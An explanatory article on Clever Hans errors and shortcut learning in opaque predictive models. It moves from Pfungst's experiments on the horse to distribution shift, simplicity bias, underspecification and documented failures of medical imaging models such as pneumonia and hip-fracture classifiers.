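# Clever Hans errors and distribution shift in opaque predictive models

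## What a Clever Hans error is, and what it means for data to shift

A Clever Hans error is a right answer that a predictive model reaches for a wrong reason. For example, a model meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays may rely on a mark that one hospital puts on its scans instead of on the lungs. It scores well while the mark is correlated with the disease, but fails when the mark disappears or appears on scans of patients without it. Such errors are hard to catch in models whose workings people cannot follow, so one proposed remedy is to build models that people can understand. The name comes from a horse in Berlin, and the experiments that exposed him are still a good guide to detecting these errors in models.

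### The horse

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who had taught him much as one would teach a child. By 1904 the horse answered questions in German by tapping his right forefoot and by nodding or shaking his head. Asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine and then ten, for 9/10. He seemed to read, tell the time, work out dates and pick the wrong note out of a chord. Von Osten charged no fee, and Hans also answered strangers when his master was away, which made fraud hard to believe. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager, found no tricks.

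Oskar Pfungst, a psychologist who worked with Carl Stumpf in Berlin, ran his experiments that October and November. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), the English version of his 1907 German book, reports what happened when he varied two conditions.

One was whether the questioner knew the answer. When Pfungst showed Hans number cards that only the horse could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the result. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so the horse's tiredness or mood could not explain the difference.

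The other condition was whether Hans could see the questioner. With large blinders on, he answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when the questioner was in view, and 2 of 35 when the questioner was certainly out of sight. Smaller blinders had earlier given unclear results, because a cue that is only partly removed can still work. In 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and Hans got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as blind ones. On that count Hans was right about half the time without seeing anybody, and the true explanation, that he relied on seeing the questioner, would have looked false.

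The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. Hans started tapping when the questioner bent forward slightly to watch his hoof, and stopped when the questioner's head jerked up very slightly at the expected count. The questioners didn't know they were doing this. Von Osten believed Hans failed when he sensed that a questioner didn't know the answer and lost respect for him. Pfungst's last step makes this explanation unlikely, because he knew the answer. He asked for 3 plus 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this sort gave similar results.

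Pfungst had removed a cue and left everything else unchanged, then supplied the same cue where it led to a wrong answer. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) ran both tests on an image classifier in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its training collection had a text source tag in the corner. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected a neural network they trained for the same task, so the pictures had not forced the first model to rely on it. These tests only work once someone suspects a particular cue, though. Pfungst could work through a horse's senses one by one, but an image has thousands of pixels and no obvious place to start.

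### What the error is, and what it is not

A Clever Hans predictor is a model that predicts correctly on its test data by using a signal unrelated to its intended task. It has learned a shortcut, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to carry over to harder conditions, such as those in the real world.

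Whether a feature is "unrelated" depends on what people want from the model. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of sorting photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a model can do well by using the background. Formally, the task defines a set of relevant input features, and any correlation between the target and a feature outside that set is spurious. If the task were to sort the same pictures by habitat, the water would be relevant and the bird's shape would be spurious. Identifying a shortcut therefore requires someone to specify the task, because statistics alone are not enough.

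Most machine-learning papers use the word confounder for the feature that a shortcut relies on, which is correlated with the label in the training data but is not a valid basis for the prediction. The source tag is one example. In causal inference, the word has a narrower meaning, a common cause that makes two things correlated, and the survey recommends reserving it for that. The broader sense has persisted in work on Clever Hans errors.

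Clever Hans errors differ from overfitting, though people often confuse the two, and Lapuschkin and colleagues describe their horse classifier as "overfitted". An overfitted model has learned quirks of its particular training examples, so it does badly on fresh examples from the same source. Developers check for this by testing the model on a random part of the data held out from training. A model that relies on a shortcut passes that test, because the confounder is in the held-out data too. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When they moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify them by position.

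A Clever Hans error also differs from an ordinary mistake in how it affects the test score. A model that bases its predictions on the lungs will sometimes miss a faint shadow, which lowers its score. Relying on the wrong signal raises a Clever Hans predictor's score, at least until conditions change.

Clever Hans errors overlap with unfair treatment of a group, but the two are not the same. Geirhos and colleagues link some problems of unfairness to shortcuts, but not all. Their example is a hiring tool at Amazon that learned from past human decisions to prefer men, and that could infer an applicant's sex from the name of a women's college even without the applicant's own name. That shortcut was unfair to women, while the horse classifier's shortcut was unfair to nobody. A lending model could rely on income, which is a good basis for predicting repayment, and still reject applicants from one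 group so often that people object.

### How data shift

Let $x$ stand for what the model receives, say a scan, and $y$ for the outcome it should predict, ill or healthy. A source of data is then a joint distribution $P(x,y)$, which gives the probability of each combination. Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution behind the training data and the one the model meets in use. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

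$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

The older names for shifts refer to the factor that changes. In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same, as when a clinic starts to see older patients but a patient with a given scan is as likely to be ill as before. In label shift, $P(y)$ changes while $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same, as when the disease becomes rarer but ill and healthy lungs each look as they did before. In concept shift, $P(y\mid x)$ changes, for instance because doctors redefine the disease.

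Suppose half of a clinic's patients are ill, and a marker appears on 90% of the ill patients' scans and 10% of the healthy patients' scans. A model that predicts "ill" whenever the marker is present, and "healthy" otherwise, is right 90% of the time. If the staff then begin to put the marker on half of all scans, regardless of illness, the model's accuracy falls to 50%. The lungs in the scan still show who is ill, so $P(y\mid x)$ for the whole scan has not changed, and in the older terminology this is covariate shift. But for a model that uses only the marker, the relationship between input and illness has changed, because the probability that a patient with the marker is ill has dropped from 90% to 50%.

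A division that does single out this case comes from Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*. They separate the features that determine the label from those that do not, and look only at the second kind, $z$. Let $p$ be the distribution in training and $q$ the one in use. Some values of $z$ occur in only one of the two; call that set $\mathcal{S}$. Others occur in both; call that set $\mathcal{T}$. Then

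$$D_{\mathrm{div}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

$D_{\mathrm{div}}$ measures diversity shift, the appearance of new features, and $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$ measures correlation shift, a change in how familiar features relate to the label. Both range from 0 to 1, and the square root gives little weight to features that rarely occur. At the invented clinic, with sums in place of integrals, $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$ is 0.4 when the marker becomes uninformative and 0.8 when its link to illness reverses, so that 10% of ill and 90% of healthy patients carry it. $D_{\mathrm{div}}$ is 0 in both cases. If every new scan instead carried a token unlike anything in training, $D_{\mathrm{div}}$ would be 1 and $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$ would be 0.

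The formulas assume that the labelling rule and the share of each label stay fixed, so they exclude concept shift and label shift. In real data, the type of shift is rarely obvious. Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, is a clear case of correlation shift because the link between colour and label flips at test time. But Ye and colleagues also measured a fair amount of correlation shift between ImageNet, a standard photo collection, and its successor ImageNet-V2, which look practically alike to a person.

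*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) uses "diversity shift" a little more broadly, to mean that new cases fall in any region of the input space that training did not cover, while the process that generates the data stays the same. In the paper's example, a fixed formula determines the output from two inputs, and the test points fall inside a hole in the middle of the training points. The example involves no misleading cue, but the model has no training data to guide its predictions in the hole.

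That example shows why shortcuts, which are properties of the model, should be distinguished from shifts, which are properties of the data. Hans did well with his shortcut as long as his questioners knew the answers and stood where he could see them, and the marker model would stay 90% accurate for years at a clinic that never changed its habits. Conversely, a model that uses only the lungs may fail on children if it was trained only on adults, though a change in the markers would not affect it. A fall in accuracy on new data is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut but doesn't prove there is one, and steady accuracy is even weaker evidence that there isn't.

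### Models that people can and cannot read

An opaque model, or black box, is one whose calculation people cannot usefully inspect. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two kinds, functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and functions that are proprietary. If its owner published it, a proprietary formula might be short enough to check quickly, but publishing every number inside a deep neural network would not help most readers understand it.

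Rudin usually calls a model interpretable if its form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. For example, the model might use few variables, or its output might never fall as a certain input rises. She describes a spectrum and gives no all-purpose definition, because what counts as readable varies by field. A common example is the generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per input variable, sometimes with terms for pairs of variables. A doctor can look at the curve for any one variable.

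A post hoc explanation describes an opaque model's behaviour without changing the model. A separate method produces it after training. One common form is the attribution map, which scores each pixel or input feature for its contribution to a single prediction. Rudin points out that such an explanation cannot match the model on every input, because it would then be equivalent to the model. She argues for using interpretable models instead in high-stakes decisions.

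Applied to Clever Hans errors, that argument conflates whether the shortcut is visible in the model, whether people notice it, and whether the model holds up better when the data change. These were separate in Hans's case. The head movement was in plain view, but the circus manager missed it. Stumpf, in his introduction to Pfungst's book, adds that visitors who had since learned which movements to expect still went home saying there was nothing in them. Finding the cue also didn't improve the horse's arithmetic.

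### Three measures

AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The marker model at the invented clinic has an AUC of 0.90, which drops to 0.5 once the marker is uninformative. Label shift does not change the AUC. If only one patient in ten were ill, the AUC would still be 0.90, but the share of flagged patients who are healthy would rise from a tenth to half.

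Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy in the group where it does worst. Each group combines a class with a confounder value, such as "ill, no marker". The marker model is wrong about everyone in that group, so its worst-group accuracy is 0% while its overall accuracy is 90%. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires someone to have already suspected the marker and recorded it.

External validation does not require such a suspicion. It means testing a model on data from a place or period that supplied none of its training data. The pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues describe did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. But external validation exposes a Clever Hans error only if the link between the cue and the label does not hold in the new data. The marker model would have passed at a second hospital with the same marking habits.

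## How a model learns the wrong signal and still passes its tests

Training a predictive model usually means searching for the rule with the smallest average error on a set of labelled examples. For a model $f$ and examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, the search tries to minimise

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$, the loss, is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the correct label. A neural network starts with random numbers, its weights, and an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent changes them in small steps that lower the loss on a few examples at a time. The formula contains predictions and labels, and nothing about how $f$ arrived at a prediction. Any feature that goes with the label in the training data can lower the average, whether or not it has anything to do with the disease.

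### Two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals supply 500 chest scans each. At hospital A 200 of the patients are ill, at hospital B only 25, and each hospital's equipment leaves a recognisable trace on its images. A model that ignored the scans could do no better than give every patient the pooled risk, 22.5%. A model that uses only the trace can give 40% to patients at A and 5% to patients at B. The usual loss for probabilities is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, and using the trace lowers the average loss from 0.53 to 0.44. Gradient descent will therefore train the model to use the trace, though the model still can't tell a sick lung from a healthy one.

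If the model calls everyone at A ill and everyone at B healthy, its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it labels correctly) is 200/225, or 89%. Its specificity (the share of healthy patients it labels correctly) is 475/775, or 61%. For a model with only two possible outputs, the AUC is the average of these two rates, about 0.75.

Counting pairs shows where that number comes from. There are 225 × 775 = 174,375 ways to pair an ill patient with a healthy one. In 95,000 of them, the ill patient is at A and the healthy one at B, and the model ranks them correctly. In 7,500, the hospitals are reversed, and the model ranks them wrongly. In the remaining 71,875, both patients are at the same hospital and get the same score. The model therefore ranks patients correctly only when comparing them across hospitals, which no doctor has to do. Within either hospital, its AUC is 0.5.

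Developers would normally shuffle the 1,000 scans and set aside perhaps 200 for testing. On average, the test set would contain 100 scans from each hospital, with 40 ill patients at A and 5 at B. These proportions match the training data, so the AUC would again be about 0.75, and a bigger sample would only make the estimate more precise. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that such a test guarantees average performance on future data from the same distribution. Computing the AUC separately for each hospital would expose the problem, but developers would have to think of grouping the scans that way.

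The pneumonia classifier that failed at new hospitals worked in much the same way. According to Geirhos and colleagues, it could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and it combined this with that system's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

### A failure without a shortcut

Differences in how common a disease is can also cause trouble for a model that looks only at the lungs. Take one with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9, and let $\pi$ be the prevalence, the share of patients who are ill. The share of its alarms that are correct is

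$$\frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi+0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

Among 1,000 patients at a prevalence of 20%, the model flags 180 of the 200 ill patients and 80 of the 800 healthy ones, so 69% of its alarms are correct. At a prevalence of 2%, it flags 18 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so about 16% of its alarms are correct. Staff who see more than five false alarms for every correct one may well conclude that the model is broken.

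Under this label shift, the model still distinguishes sick lungs from healthy ones as well as before, so its AUC does not change. An alarm still multiplies the odds of illness by nine, from 1:4 to 9:4 in the first population and from 1:49 to 9:49 in the second. Anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct the predicted probabilities without retraining. Such a correction would not help the hospital model distinguish between patients at A, because that model gives them all the same score.

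### The rules a random test cannot separate

The scans also show the lungs, so the hospital model could have learned a better rule. Geirhos and colleagues named this problem "shortcut learning" and included under it earlier work that had used names such as "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect".

In the star-and-moon pictures used by Geirhos and colleagues, at least three rules pass a test on randomly held-out examples. A network could go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The test score doesn't distinguish these rules, so which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into its architecture, training data, loss and training algorithm. The network that learned position was fully connected, meaning that every pixel has its own weights. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all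 over the image, could not have taken that shortcut. More pictures with the same layout would not have changed the result, and Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large real datasets usually contain many shortcut opportunities.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Researchers had mostly treated it as a benefit, because simple rules often work on new examples. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) set out to measure its drawbacks. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone.

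Shah and colleagues built several artificial datasets, including one with 50 input coordinates. A single threshold on the first coordinate separated the two classes. On each of the others, the classes lay in five alternating bands, so separating them took four thresholds. Any one coordinate was enough for 100% accuracy. After training, the researchers shuffled the values of chosen coordinates among the test examples, which broke their link with the label. When they shuffled the simple coordinate, the networks' accuracy fell to chance. When they shuffled all the others together, the predictions did not change at all. Networks trained without the simple coordinate learned the banded ones perfectly, but networks trained with it did not use them, even when there were 249 banded coordinates and one simple one.

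This preference for the simple feature has been proved for a smaller version of the data, in which one of the $d$ coordinates is simple, one has three bands and the rest are noise. When gradient descent trains a network with one hidden layer of $k$ units on these data, the weights on the simple coordinate grow, with high probability, to about $2/\sqrt{k}$. The weights on the banded coordinate stay close to their starting values, which makes them smaller than the simple coordinate's weights by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$.

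The bias persisted even when it lowered accuracy. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple coordinate so that no rule based on it could exceed 95% accuracy. Each of the other coordinates, now with seven bands, still allowed 100%. The networks relied on the noisy coordinate alone and scored about 95% on the test. A developer with real data would probably have been pleased with that score and would have had no way of knowing that 100% was possible.

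In another experiment, each image showed a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only usable signal.

It is less certain how far simplicity bias explains shortcuts in real data. Shah and colleagues say the connection depends on the hypothesis that misleading features tend to be simple. This is plausible for a metal token, which always looks the same, unlike pneumonia. But Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the earlier results used partly artificial data because researchers had no general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias under it for networks with one hidden layer.

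Models can also learn shortcuts for reasons other than simplicity. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites work in which models took a shortcut that was no easier to learn than the intended rule. A model can also favour a shortcut because it is less noisy than the relevant features, and very large networks can memorise the exceptions. At the clinic where a marker gives the right answer for 90% of patients, such a network could use the marker for those patients and memorise the other 10% of scans. Its training error would then be zero, so further training would not push it to use the lungs. Conversely, *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a bias towards simplicity can do harm even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, when one group of examples is more complex for the model than another.

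### Underspecification

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, which has two unknowns: the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average time $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so early case counts can determine only that difference. If it is 0.2 per day, the epidemic could peak with 30% of the population infected at once ($\beta=0.3$, $D=10$ days) or with under 5% ($\beta=0.7$, $D=2$ days). Both versions fit the early data equally well, and which one training returns depends on the search's starting values.

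Neural networks have millions of weights to fit. To see how much this matters, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network many times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. Fifty copies of one image classifier had almost identical accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points around 75.9%. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. That comparison used only 287 images from the new camera, but a statistical test indicated that the result was unlikely to be due to chance.

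Among the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, the language experiment is closest to Clever Hans errors. They trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. A model can take a shortcut on this task by guessing from stereotypes about who does which job. They measured use of this shortcut by the correlation between a model's preferences and the actual share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the versions and was almost unrelated to accuracy. So models could score well without relying strongly on the shortcut, but some relied on it strongly anyway.

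Linear models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so a modeller can swap one for another with little effect on the score. The models performed similarly on British participants, but their performance varied widely on others, and the correlation between a model's ranks in the two groups was only 0.135. Anyone can read a linear model's weights, but they don't show which of two variants that occur together affects eye pressure.

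Simplicity bias should lead every training run to the same feature, while underspecification lets runs learn different ones. The first probably applies when one feature is much simpler than the others, and the second when several are about equally easy to learn. Both differ from what D'Amour and colleagues call structural failure, where the model with the best possible test score has to use the confounder. The two hospitals are an example if the scans are hard to read, because knowing the hospital then adds information that the lungs don't provide.

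Retraining with several seeds can help distinguish underspecification from structural causes and simplicity bias. If the copies diverge under changed conditions, the procedure is underspecified. If they all fail in the same way, the cause could be structural or simplicity bias. The difference matters for repair because removing the confounder will lower the test score in a structural case but need not in an underspecified one.

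### Where the misleading link comes from

A hospital's trace on a scan can help a model predict illness only if something connects the trace with illness. Das and Tan (2026), in *From Signals to Causes*, describe medical data with a short chain of equations. Risk factors determine the disease, the disease and the scanning conditions together determine the image, and the disease determines the outcome. Nothing in these equations links the scanner to the disease, so the scanner's trace would appear in the image but predict nothing.

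A wrong signal can predict the outcome because the two share a common cause. If hospital A serves a town with an older population, then where patients live affects both which machine scans them and how likely they are to be ill. Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) give another case in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*. Obesity generally predicts heart disease, but smokers tend to weigh less and have more heart disease. A model trained on the general population, without data on smoking, could do badly at a rehabilitation centre full of former smokers. The probability of heart disease given both weight and smoking would be the same in both groups, but the model learned the probability given weight alone, which would differ.

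Selecting cases can also create a link between things that are unrelated in the population. Suppose that among 1,000 people 10% have pneumonia and 10% have a broken wrist, independently of each other, and that a hospital admits anyone with either. It admits 190 people: 10 with both, 90 with only pneumonia and 90 with only a broken wrist. Only 10% of the patients with a broken wrist have pneumonia, while all of those without one do. A model trained on these admissions would learn to predict pneumonia whenever the wrist is intact. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls such links sampling-induced, and a representative sample removes them. The link between waterbirds and water exists in nature, so even a representative sample would contain it.

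Effective treatment can make a risk factor look protective in the data. Imagine that a chronic condition raises the risk of dying from pneumonia from 10% to 20%, but doctors treat patients with the condition so intensively that only 5% of them die. In the records, 5% of patients with the condition die, compared with 10% of those without it, so a model trained on these records will predict a lower risk for patients with the condition. Its predictions are accurate as long as doctors keep treating these patients intensively. If the hospital starts sending them home because their predicted risk is low, their risk returns to 20%. Real pneumonia records contained this kind of pattern for asthma.

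### When a non-causal signal is a legitimate predictor

Despite these examples, a model can be right to use signals that don't cause the outcome. In diagnosis, the shadow on a scan is useful evidence because the disease causes it. Background facts about the patient are a more serious objection to using only causes. A doctor who knows that 40% of the patients at hospital A are ill is right to take this into account, and a model that does the same gives accurate probabilities as long as the figure holds.

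Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) work out when such background information helps, in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*. Let $y$ be the disease, $x$ a measurement such as a heart tracing, and $v$ a fact about the patient, such as body mass index, that affects the tracing. Body mass index can also directly contribute to a thickened heart muscle, the disease in their example. By Bayes' rule,

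$$P(y\mid x,v)=\frac{P(x\mid y,v)\,P(y\mid v)}{\sum_{y'}P(x\mid y',v)\,P(y'\mid v)}$$

If the model is applied to a heavier population, $P(v)$ changes but does not appear on the right-hand side, so a model that uses both $x$ and $v$ stays correct. A model that uses only the tracing in general becomes wrong, because it has in effect averaged over the old population's weights.

In a simulation, Blaas and colleagues trained models on data in which 40% of patients had the characteristic $v$. They chose an extreme case, in which a high reading meant illness in patients without $v$ and health in patients with it. When the share of patients with $v$ rose above 80%, the model that did not use $v$ did worse than random guessing, while the model that used it remained as good as one fitted to the new population. In milder settings, the two models performed almost equally well.

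The advice changes when $v$ doesn't cause the disease but shares a common cause with it. A new population can then have a different $P(y\mid v)$, and including $v$ can make the model less robust than leaving it out. The two situations can look the same in the training data, so a developer needs medical knowledge, or data from the place where the model will be used, to tell them apart.

A model can legitimately base a prediction on a signal that doesn't cause the outcome, but the link between the two has to hold wherever the model is used, and it has to keep holding after the model is introduced. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The link between ink and cancer may hold at every clinic where doctors look first, but it disappears if the model is supposed to help them decide which spots are suspicious.

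Whether a signal is suitable also depends on the purpose of the prediction. The low death rate among intensively treated patients is a sound basis for estimating how many deaths a hospital will have next month under its present care, but it is dangerous to use it to decide who can do without that care. Similarly, hospital A's 40% is useful for planning beds, but it is a shortcut for reading scans, even if the figure never changes, because it doesn't identify which of the 500 patients are ill.

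Some signals are hard to classify as right or wrong. D'Amour and colleagues examined models that predict acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors order extra blood tests for patients who worry them, so the timing and choice of tests help indicate risk. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed the tests that were not directly relevant, the models did worse, some much more so than others. Relying on timing would be harmless at a hospital that never changed its routines. But in a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time stamps scored just as well on the standard test, so the reliance was unnecessary.

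## Documented failures in medical prediction

At the two invented hospitals, a trace on the scan alone raised a model's score. Researchers have found the same effect at real hospitals, and in the most convincing cases they deliberately changed the cue, as Pfungst did.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of scans from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. They trained a neural network on scans from Mount Sinai and NIH and kept the Indiana scans for external validation. Its AUC was 0.931 on new scans from Mount Sinai and NIH and 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

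The network's AUC was 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on the NIH scans alone. The combined figure is higher because AUC measures how often a model ranks an ill patient above a healthy one, and at these pneumonia rates, about 73% of the possible pairs have the ill patient at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at NIH. A rule that ignored the scan and used only each hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861. To reach 0.931 overall, the network must have ranked pairs from different hospitals correctly about 98% of the time.

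A second network, trained to identify the hospital each scan came from, was correct for 99.95% of NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans. The metal token that technicians place on the patient made this easier, but cropping it out would not have prevented it. When the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per scan were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

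Since the cue was available, Zech and colleagues tested whether a pneumonia model would use it. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every set, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, new scans from both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
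| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the gap between the two rates grew, the network did better on scans from the hospitals it had trained on, but not on scans from Indiana. It is less certain that the unbalanced networks did worse in Indiana than the balanced one, because only 39 Indiana scans showed pneumonia and the 95% confidence intervals for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

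Using scans from only one hospital would not have solved the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays in a test set came from the wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours, with air showing as white. The inversion is obvious on an X-ray, but the researchers noticed it only when they went through the images by hand.

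### How much of the fall was the shortcut

The pooled network's AUC in Indiana (0.815) was higher than its AUC at either of the hospitals it had trained on, so the drop from 0.931 reflects a misleading initial figure rather than a decline in Indiana. The pooled network also did better in Indiana than networks trained on data from Mount Sinai alone (0.756) or NIH alone (0.725), although these intervals overlap too. An Indiana hospital choosing among the three would have had no reason to avoid the pooled network.

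Zech and colleagues set their network's threshold on each test set so that it caught at least 95% of the pneumonia cases. On the pooled scans, 27.9% of those it flagged were pneumonia cases, compared with 1.3% in Indiana. Most of that drop came from label shift. Prevalence was about 10% in the pooled test set and 1% in Indiana, and this difference alone would have lowered the figure to about 3% if sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same. The rest came from specificity, which was 71% on the pooled scans and 23% in Indiana. Specificity was also 23% on the NIH scans alone.

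The hospitals also differed in what they counted as pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, the labelling software counted a scan as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other two sources used stricter criteria. The patients differed too. Most Mount Sinai scans came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana scans came from outpatients. Zech and colleagues believe that either difference could explain a large gap in the recorded pneumonia rates.

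Changing the definition of a disease can lower a model's score even if the model uses no shortcut. Suppose that 10 scans in 100 show definite pneumonia and 20 are doubtful, and that a model flags all the definite cases and no others. Its sensitivity is 100% at a hospital that counts only definite cases as pneumonia, but 33% at one that also counts the doubtful cases. This is concept shift, because the lungs and the model are the same at both hospitals and only the definition differs. Retraining the model to ignore the scanner would not fix it.

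Pathologists often disagree when they grade prostate cancer, so a model may score worse at a new site either because it grades that site's slides less accurately or because the local pathologists grade differently. Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025), in *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, set out a plan for separating these two causes. One experienced pathologist regrades a sample of slides from every site, which gives all the sites a common standard. If the model still does worse at a new site by that standard, the local pathologists' habits cannot be the reason. The plan also separates test sites that share a scanner with the training data from those that share neither scanner nor laboratory.

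Leakage can be mistaken for a shortcut. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* (Khang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicted lung-cancer mutations from microscope images and at first looked very promising. Later analyses suggested that the model might have relied on confounders, or that some samples might have been in both the training and the test data. Testing it on new patients from the same laboratories would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that had only memorised samples should fail on new ones.

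### Hip fractures, with the patients matched

Because a scanner's trace is hard to cut out of an image, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues tested whether a model relied on it by changing the set of test patients (*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, 2019). They had trained the model on 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 572 of which showed a fracture, and its AUC on other patients was 0.78. From the same kind of image, they could also predict 19 other facts about the patient and the visit, all better than chance, including whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79) and which model of scanner took the picture (AUC 1.00).

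The perfect score means that the scanner can be identified from the image. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly cites it as showing that the fracture can be predicted from the scanner.

To find out which of these facts the fracture model relied on, Badgeley and colleagues kept all 207 test scans with fractures and chose about as many without. They chose the second group several times, each time matching it to the fracture group on more characteristics. A model can't use a characteristic to tell the groups apart if it is equally common in both.

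| How the scans without fractures were chosen | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables such as scanner, department and priority | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the model was no better than chance (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching only on age and sex, as other researchers had done, would not have revealed the problem.

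The steps in the table have different implications. A recent fall is a sound reason to suspect a fracture, so the loss from 0.76 to 0.67 is not evidence of a bad predictor. The loss matters if the model is supposed to give a radiologist independent evidence from the image, because the radiologist already knows about the fall and may count it twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who combined the image model's output with the patient's details as if they were independent. The simulated doctor's AUC was 0.84, below the 0.86 of a model that allowed for the overlap but above the 0.79 for the patient's details alone.

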